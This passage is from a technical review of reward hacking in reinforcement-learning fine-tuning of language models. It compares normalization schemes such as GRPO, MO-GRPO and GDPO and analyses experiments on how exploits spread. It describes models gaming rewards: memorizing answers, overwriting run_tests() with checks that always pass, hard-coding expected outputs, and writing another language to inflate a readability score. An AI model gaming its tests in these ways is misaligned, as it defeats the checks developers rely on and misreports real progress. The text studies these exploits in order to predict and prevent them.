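Hu and colleagues' experiment on general chat tasks is weak evidence about reward hacking. GRPO's reward rose quickly along with its KL divergence from the original model, which they interpret as a sign of hacking. REINFORCE++ stayed closer to the original model, but it also used one response per prompt instead of GRPO's four, and it included the KL penalty in the reward, while GRPO normally puts it in the loss. On Chat-Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the two methods scored 46.7 and 46.8.

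A more striking comparison used only 30 training questions, from the AIME 2024 math competition. GRPO reached 95% accuracy on them but 0% on the 2025 competition, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. The GRPO model memorized the 30 answers within a few steps, earning reward without learning the intended skill. The reported success rates over 16 attempts, 0.4% for GRPO and 40% for REINFORCE++, are harder to trust, because solving just one of the test's 30 questions would give 3.3%.

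With larger training sets, the differences were smaller. On logic puzzles, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 against GRPO's 55.7. For an agent that solves math problems with Python, REINFORCE++ with baseline averaged 24.1%, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared the methods on the same models and data. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 math problems, sampling 8 responses to each of 128 prompts per step, with no KL penalty. With rewards of 0 and 1, group normalization was more stable and ended at a higher accuracy than batch normalization or no normalization. Training with batch normalization often collapsed, which they attribute to unbalanced batches dominated by a few outliers. The paper gives the accuracies only as curves, so the gap is hard to state precisely.

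When they changed the rewards to −1 and 1, batch normalization worked well again. Its formula can't explain this, because the change doubles both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation, which leaves the advantages the same. The cause may be an unreported detail of the program or ordinary variation between runs, and the published settings list only one random seed. Hu and colleagues also recommend rewards of −1 and 1 for basic REINFORCE++. The change could matter there because the penalty is whitened together with the reward, so doubling the gap between rewards halves the penalty's relative strength.

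Liu, Liu and colleagues next removed only the division by the standard deviation from batch normalization. On easy problems, the standard deviation of the rewards fell quickly as the model learned, and training was more stable without the division. On hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high and the division made little difference. Both results fit the idea that Adam cancels a steady factor but not a rapidly changing one.

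Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation worked best for both model sizes. This comparison changes only the divisor, whereas full batch normalization also replaces the group mean with a baseline that ignores differences in difficulty. The result supports dividing by the batch standard deviation for learning math, but the experiment didn't track exploits. The researchers also removed many true-or-false questions from the training data because models could reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

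### When one part of the reward dominates

Many trainers add several rewards together, such as one for accuracy and one for style. Under GRPO, the part that varies most within a group has the most influence on the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that in large groups, if the parts are uncorrelated, each part's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two parts have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

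MO-GRPO divides each part of the reward by its own standard deviation within the group, then adds the parts together. If the K parts are uncorrelated, each part's correlation with the sum is 1/√K, or 0.71 for two parts.

Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward was dominant and easy to exploit. It did not check whether the output was in Chinese, so the model could earn a high score by writing simple text in another language.

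| Share of outputs not in Chinese | Original model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without a language penalty | 14.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% | 5.6% |
| Trained with a language penalty | 14.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Dr. GRPO did no better than GRPO because removing the division from the total reward leaves the balance between its parts the same. Normalizing each part separately changes that balance, and here it stopped the exploit from spreading. A large penalty for output in the wrong language also removed almost all of the problem, even under GRPO (last row).

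On English-to-Japanese translation, Ichihara and colleagues also tested normalizing each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated once from older data. Neither this method nor MO-GRPO led to reward hacking, which suggests that the relative scale of the rewards matters more than normalization within each group. Fixed scales also avoid magnifying tiny differences within a group, but they can become outdated when the data changes.

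### When separate normalization inflates a minor part

Normalizing each reward separately can also give an insignificant reward far too much influence. Suppose an agent earns 10 for finishing a chore and an easily exploited bonus of 0.1. In a group of four rollouts, one finishes the chore and another collects the bonus.

| Rollout | Total reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with separate normalization |
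|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the chore | 10 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Collects the bonus | 0.1 | −0.56 | 1.15 |
| Does neither | 0 | −0.59 | −1.15 |
| Does neither | 0 | −0.59 | −1.15 |

Under GRPO, the reward for finishing the chore keeps the divisor large, and the rollout with the bonus has a negative advantage. Normalizing each reward separately gives the bonus as much weight as the chore. GRPO inflates a small bonus mainly in groups where the main reward doesn't vary, whereas separate normalization can inflate it in any group where the bonus varies. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can cause problems when some reward models are less reliable than others.

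*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by applying the weights after the division. It normalizes each part of the reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight, adds the parts and whitens the sum over the batch. If the bonus in the example has a weight of 0.01, the rollout that earns it has an advantage of −0.56 before the final whitening, about the same as under GRPO. In a group where every attempt at the chore fails, the bonus adds at most 0.017 to the advantage. This amount stays small after whitening as long as other groups contain finished chores, but if every attempt in the batch fails, whitening enlarges it again.

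GDPO was designed to preserve useful differences between rewards. In a group of two responses, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage regardless of the size of the reward difference. GDPO gives it twice as much advantage when it satisfies two more requirements than the other response as when it satisfies one more. Other researchers have adopted the method. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a search agent.

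Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the model reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format. The division probably helped by magnifying format differences in groups where correctness hardly varied. The same amplification let the prediction bonus dominate training, but here the smaller reward was for something the developers wanted.

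GDPO did not stop an easy reward from dominating early in training. When reasoning models were trained on math with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost accuracy than GRPO did.

Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on a 7-billion-parameter model, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. This is consistent with the growth laws, which predict that a smaller weight slows the spread of short responses but still lets them take over as long as they receive more total reward.

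Changing the reward itself worked better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. The original model scored 55.4%, so only GDPO with the conditional reward improved on it. Under GDPO, the share of responses over the length limit also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, because short wrong answers no longer earned any reward.

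## Measured takeovers: a planted keyword and 325 coding runs

The growth laws predict how much longer a rare exploit needs to take over than a common one. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes the most direct test, in which the company secretly rewarded a small model for writing particular words. The results rule out the plain-gradient law more clearly than they support any alternative. Larger coding experiments show that an exploit's starting share often isn't enough to predict when it takes over.

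### Six rewarded words

The researchers asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to write a story about an ancient forest. In each run, a story earned the hidden reward if it contained one chosen word that the prompt never mentioned. The runs lasted 100 steps, with 128 stories per step and a learning rate of 0.0001. A program can check for the word exactly, so the share of stories containing it is easy to track.

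The table compares the measured times with three growth laws. Since the laws give only relative times, the calculated columns are scaled to match the 11 steps that "forgotten" took.

| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Measured steps to 50% | Replicator equation | Three-halves law | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
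| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 88 | 431 |

The takeover time for "copper" was 4.1 times as long as for "forgotten." The replicator equation predicts a ratio of 2.3, the three-halves law 5.7 and the plain gradient about 20. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% at step 100, which is within sampling error of 50% for a batch of 128 stories, so its takeover time was probably close to 100 steps.

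None of the three laws fits every word. "Midnight" took over exactly when the replicator equation predicts, "ocean" and "copper" took over between the times predicted by that equation and the three-halves law, and "Tuesday" took longer than either predicts. The plain gradient fits worst, because it predicts that neither "ocean" nor "copper" would reach 50% within the run.

Prime Intellect concludes that above a starting frequency of about 1%, each doubling shortens the takeover by 3 to 5 steps, and that the relationship flattens below that. In the table, the relationship gets steeper for most of the rare words. Each halving of the frequency added about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight" and about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean." The single halving from "copper" to "Tuesday" added at least 55. Only "ocean" and "copper," which took almost the same time, fit a flattening curve.

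The company concluded more broadly that no word was too rare to be amplified, which is consistent with all three laws. But every word tested had appeared at least once before training, so the experiment cannot show that the conclusion holds for exploits that never appear in the samples.

### Why the keyword test is weak

The starting frequencies of the rarest words are very uncertain. All six frequencies are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers counted words in 640 stories, or five batches. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times.

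Two occurrences in 640 stories are compatible with a true frequency from about 0.04% to 1.1%. Over that range, the predicted increase from "forgotten" to "copper" is 1.8- to 3.2-fold under the replicator equation, 3- to 16-fold under the three-halves law, and 6- to 160-fold under the plain gradient. The measured increase of 4.1-fold falls only within the range for the three-halves law. This is mild evidence for an intermediate law, but the ranges account for only one source of error, the sampling error in the count of two.

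Luck in the early batches also affects the timing. If "Tuesday" appears once in 640 stories, a batch of 128 has about an 18% chance of containing it. One run might reward it in the first step and another only after ten steps, but the post reports a single time for each word.

A fixed delay at the start of every run would also distort the ratios. For example, the trainer updates the model on stories from a slightly older version of it, so changes appear in the measurements a little late. If this delay were three steps in each run, subtracting it would leave 8 steps for "forgotten" and 42 for "copper", a 5.25-fold increase, which is closer to the three-halves prediction.

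The words also differ in how well they suit the story. When Prime Intellect rewarded "copper," the rest of the vocabulary hardly changed, because a copper key or copper-colored leaves fit easily into a forest tale. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12 and "river" by 10, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The researchers suggest that the model had to switch from atmospheric fairy tales to more specific adventure stories to include a weekday.

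The two-behavior model does not include this change in style. "Tuesday" may have spread slowly both because it was rare and because it required a different kind of story. A cleaner test would keep the word fixed and vary its starting frequency, for instance by first fine-tuning copies of the model on stories that contain it at different rates.

### The update rule behind the keyword runs

The post doesn't specify the advantage rule, the clipping rule or the optimizer, but in May 2026 Prime Intellect's documentation gave the default advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation. The same page includes that division and PPO's ratio clipping as examples of code that users can add.

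The default limit on policy changes was less settled. Documentation from spring 2026 describes a Prime Intellect loss that capped the probability ratio multiplying each token's advantage, but release notes had by then listed a different loss, IPO, as the new default in the company's trainer. IPO ignores a token once its probability has changed by more than a fixed amount, which Prime Intellect later documented as 0.1. In a post on its algorithms, the company calls its loss "DPPO-style", after the method of Qi and colleagues that limits absolute changes in probability.

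Like DPPO's limit, it barely restrains a rare word, whose probability could rise from 0.1% to about 10% before IPO ignored it.

Prime Intellect's configuration lets users choose an optimizer, but the post doesn't report which one the keyword runs used. The runs probably trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed, because their learning rate of 0.0001 matches the adapter default in Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations*. The post doesn't report the group size either, although a sample configuration from Prime Intellect pairs batches of 128 with groups of 8.

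If the runs used these defaults, they had no group normalization and hardly any clipping. With plain gradient descent, "copper" should then have taken about 20 times as long as "forgotten." The measured ratio was only 4.1, which suggests that something else helped the rare words, and Adam is the most likely candidate. The earlier Adam calculation gives a ratio of 2.7 for 128 rollouts per step and no competing gradient. A competing gradient raises that ratio toward 20, so Adam could produce the measured value. But adjusting the competing gradient could make the calculation match almost any ratio between 2.7 and 20, and the runs don't test the calculation.

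### Competition from the visible task

In another set of runs, the hidden word was "silver" and the prompts also stated explicit requirements. One asked for exactly five sentences about the benefits of exercise, all in lowercase and without commas. The total reward was a weighted average of a visible score for these requirements and the hidden reward for "silver." The researchers changed how the visible score worked but kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same.

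| Visible score | How the visible score behaved | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements or nothing | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest requirement only | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

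"Silver" spread faster in the three runs where the visible score gave the model nothing to learn than in the other two. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition between gradients: an improvable task uses up a limited learning signal that the exploit would otherwise absorb. If the scoring made no difference, five single runs would still fall in this order one time in ten. Two runs on the 1-billion-parameter model that appear to use the same setup, with no system message, reached one half at steps 58 and 64, which roughly indicates the variation between repeats.

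The plain gradient does not explain this competition. With only the mean subtracted, variation in the visible score adds noise to the update but leaves the average push on "silver" unchanged, unless responses with "silver" tend to do better or worse on the requirements. Group normalization would explain it, because variation in the visible score enlarges the divisor, but the default trainer doesn't divide. Adam could produce the same effect parameter by parameter, since gradients from a task the model can still improve on enlarge √v.

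The exploit spread faster when the researchers also banned the letter "v," even though every response with "silver" then broke a rule and lost some visible reward. That loss should have slowed the exploit by narrowing its reward gap. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the ban made the visible task too hard to improve on.

Forbidding the exploit's subject in the prompt also backfired. When the 1-billion-parameter model was told not to write about metals or metallic colors, "silver" took off at step 41, compared with step 64 without a system message. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the steps were 53 and 66. The researchers suspect that naming metals makes the model more likely to mention silver. In the two-behavior model, that would correspond to a higher starting share, but the post doesn't report starting shares for these prompts.

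The researchers also found that the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of when the share of "silver" passed one half. The variance of a 0-or-1 reward is always largest at a share of one half, so the peak is not evidence for one growth law over another.

### 325 coding runs and two loopholes

A planted word is a convenient exploit, but unlike a coding shortcut, it usually lets the model keep doing the task. For SimHack, Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters could cheat on LeetCode problems. The runs contain 75,399 training steps and more than 19 million rollouts. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed either the real tests or a weaker check earned another 3.

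The weaker check creates one of two loopholes:

- In the *overwrite* problems, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model writes its own run_tests(), the weaker check uses that version.
- In the *lazy* problems, the prompt asks for minimal code that passes the visible examples, and the weaker check runs only those examples. The model can hard-code the expected answers.

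Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of all sampled rollouts are hacks. This onset resembles the takeover time in the growth laws, except that it averages over the prompts in a batch. If a run never reaches one half, the evaluation uses its final step as the onset.

The standard recipe used GRPO with 16 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The optimizer was AdamW with β2 at 0.99, lower than the usual 0.999. With the lower value, the first exploit after a long quiet period moves a parameter by about one times the learning rate, instead of 3.2 times.

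Hacking began earlier in runs with more rollouts per prompt. Deng and colleagues explain that larger groups are more likely to contain a rare hack for training to reinforce. The two-behavior model of GRPO also predicts an earlier onset with larger groups, but with more rollouts needed in total for a rare exploit. A developer with a fixed number of steps and one with a fixed sampling budget could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how group size affects the exploit.

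The learning rate also changed the onset. If it only rescaled time, lowering it from 0.00007 to 0.00003 would make hacking take 2.3 times as long. But the learning rate also fell along a cosine curve during each run, so updates were smaller when an exploit emerged late. Modestly lowering the learning rate could therefore keep hacking below one half until the run ended, even if the exploit was still growing.

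### Prompt order and the starting hack rate

The order of the training problems also affected hacking, even with the same problems and initial model. Putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that the easy-first order concentrates hard problems late in training, where correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. This fits the growth laws, in which an exploit has a larger reward gap on problems that the model seldom solves honestly.

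They then used their simulator to choose four problem orders that should delay hacking, and tested them in real runs. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders. Accuracy before the onset, counting only honest solutions, was also higher by a relative 4.7%. The simpler orders included one that put the most hackable problems first, so a developer who already shuffles the problems might gain more or less than the average suggests.

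One policy hacked more often before training than another but took substantially longer to reach a hack rate of one half. Under the simplest growth laws, this can happen only if the policies also differ in their reward gap or in how quickly they learn. For instance, a model that solves more problems honestly has a smaller reward gap, which can outweigh a higher starting hack rate.

The definition of a hack may also explain part of the mismatch. In the overwrite problems, Deng and colleagues count a response as a hack if its run_tests() rejects the correct reference solution or is strictly weaker than the real tests, even when the response doesn't earn the reward. A model that often writes faulty tests would then start with a high hack rate but few rewarded hacks. Training reinforces only rewarded hacks, so their frequency should predict the onset better than the total hack rate does.

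The behavior that takes over can also start as a small share of what the detector flags. In the lazy problems, most early responses that passed only the visible examples were ordinary incorrect programs. Clear hard-coding was much rarer at first, but it eventually dominated training.

### The equations inside SimHack

SimHack replaces the language model with a table that lists, for every problem, the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other response. The initial probabilities come from samples of the untrained model. SimHack then repeatedly draws rollouts from the table and updates it.

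The simulator normalizes each rollout's reward as GRPO does. For each problem, it averages the normalized rewards of correct solutions and hacks over all rollouts. If the other rollouts all earn the same lower reward, the average signal from the hacks equals the group step in the two-behavior model of GRPO. SimHack therefore starts from nearly the same growth law, but adds a learned influence between problems.

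Let d be the amount by which training has moved a behavior's log-odds on one problem, relative to responses in the "other" category. At every step, the simulator calculates

g = Ad + b

m = β × (previous m) + (1 − β)g

and adds ρm to d, where ρ follows the learning-rate schedule. Both A and b are weighted sums of the signals from every problem in the batch. The b term moves the log-odds directly, while the A term strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made. The momentum m smooths the result over several steps, and the simulator learns its coefficient β from data.

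With hundreds of problems, a separate weight for each pair would require far too many parameters. Deng and colleagues instead give each problem and behavior short lists of numbers that describe how it sends and receives influence. The simulator multiplies these numbers to get the weights, and fits them by maximizing the likelihood of the behaviors observed in a few real runs.

This influence can dominate when an exploit is rare on one problem and common on another, as in the earlier model of two prompts with shared parameters. When it does, the exploit's starting share on the first problem has little effect on the timing.

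SimHack includes momentum but leaves out clipping and Adam's division by √v. It can still reproduce the effect of a constant divisor, which only rescales the learned weights. Dividing by √v should have the same effect when the ordinary task keeps √v steady, so the simulator's success is compatible with the earlier calculation for shared parameters.

### Predicting the onset in larger models

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all trained with one recipe. They then predicted the onset in the 4-billion-parameter model for eight recipes, using only samples from before training. Each recipe had ten real runs, which they repeatedly split into five for evaluation and five to serve as a competing prediction.

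| Prediction method | Error in the median onset | Rank correlation between recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack, fitted to the smaller model | 11.3% | 0.85 |

The test design exaggerates the SimHack simulator's apparent lead over running the actual experiment five times. When five of the ten runs have a late median, the other five tend to have an early one, which roughly doubles the apparent error of using one five to predict the other. A method that knew the median of all ten runs would therefore have an error of about 12%, so the simulator was about as accurate as this test can detect.

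The recipe with the lower learning rate also adds little to the comparison, because both methods had an error of exactly zero on it. This is probably because none of its runs reached the onset and the evaluation assigned them all the same final step. Across the other seven recipes, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs.

The errors of the real runs show how much chance affects the onset. The median onsets of two sets of five runs differed by an average of only 9% for the easy-first recipe, but 45% for the recipe that put the most hackable problems last. When chance matters this much, a single run per setting, as in the keyword experiment, could easily give a misleading estimate of a twofold difference between recipes.

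SimHack's appendices don't isolate the effects of clipping, group normalization or Adam in the real runs. The listed settings leave out the clipping range and the number of updates per batch, so it isn't clear whether clipping was active. The appendices also don't include an ablation of the simulator. The simulator's accuracy shows that normalized rewards, momentum and influence between problems are sufficient to forecast these runs, but a simulator without the division by the standard deviation might do equally well after fitting its own weights. Some of the 325 runs also varied the KL penalty, but SimHack doesn't report a separate comparison for them.

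### Failed hacks, retreat and rebound

The growth laws assume that an exploit earns the same reward throughout training. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied a case where the model's early hacks didn't work. They used GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation, to train two small instruction-following models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could replace run_tests(). Code again earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests.

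Hacking rose, fell and rose again:

| Phase | Approximate steps | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Failed hacking | 0–10 | Often replaced the tests, but with checks that its own solution failed |
| Retreat | 10–25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success |
| Rebound | 25 onward | Replaced the tests with print statements that always passed |

Both models followed this path with all five random seeds. A single logistic curve can't reproduce it, because a logistic share moves in only one direction. The plain-gradient and three-halves laws for two behaviors can't either, because the sign of a fixed reward gap determines which way the share moves in all of these laws.

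The path makes more sense if the two exploits are tracked separately. Writing faulty tests was common at the start but earned little, so training suppressed it. Printing a success message earned the full reward and could spread from a much lower share. The combined hacking rate then falls and rises, even if each behavior follows an ordinary growth law. Wu and Tang suggest that honest attempts during the retreat taught the models what a passing output looks like. That is possible, but the rebound could also have started from print-style hacks already present at a low rate. The paper doesn't report how common those were at the start.

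To find out what drives the rebound, Wu and Tang varied how easily honest success could be reinforced. With easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but the weaker Llama model did return to it. They then limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10 in a batch of 256. Lower limits made the retreat shorter and the rebound earlier in both models.

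The limit is the stronger evidence because it changes the learning signal that honest solutions provide without changing the problems. It supports the growth laws' prediction that an exploit spreads more slowly once honest solutions are common.

### Penalties that group normalization cancels

Wu and Tang also tested penalties that make the effect of group normalization unusually easy to see. They scored each rollout by how strongly the model's internal activations resembled those for sentences about taking shortcuts. They then reduced the reward of rollouts with above-average scores before GRPO normalized the group, using a coefficient α to set the size of the penalty.

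Suppose half of a group are successful hacks that earn 3.5, half are failures that earn 0.5, and the score separates them perfectly. The next table shows the results of the paper's penalty formulas for this group alongside the hacking rates the researchers measured for Phi-4-mini after training.

| Penalty | Calculated reward of a hack | Calculated advantage of a hack | Measured hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
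| None | 3.5 | +1 | 99.9% |
| Subtraction, α = 2 | 1.5 | +1 | 64.8% |
| Multiplication, α = 1 | 0.94 | +1 | 84.0% |
| Multiplication, α = 2 | −1.6 | −1 | 24.9% |

Two of the penalties remove most of the hack's lead without reversing it. Dividing by the standard deviation then restores the lead to its original size, so these two penalties don't change the update in this group. Only the multiplicative penalty with α = 2 gives hacks a lower reward than failures, and it had by far the lowest measured hacking rate.

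The weaker penalties still helped somewhat, perhaps because they are larger when hacks are rare. A lone hack in a group of 16 has a shortcut score nearly four standard deviations above the mean, so all three penalties push its reward below that of a failure. With α at 1, the multiplicative penalty stops working once a group contains four hacks. An exploit that passes this threshold by chance could spread at full speed.

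Wu and Tang instead attribute the success of multiplication to the way it concentrates the penalty on high-reward hacks and leaves other rollouts nearly untouched. Both explanations may be right, since a real shortcut score is also imperfect and sometimes penalizes honest solutions. Training the same models without the division would help separate the explanations, because the two weaker penalties should then slow the exploit even in groups where hacks are common.
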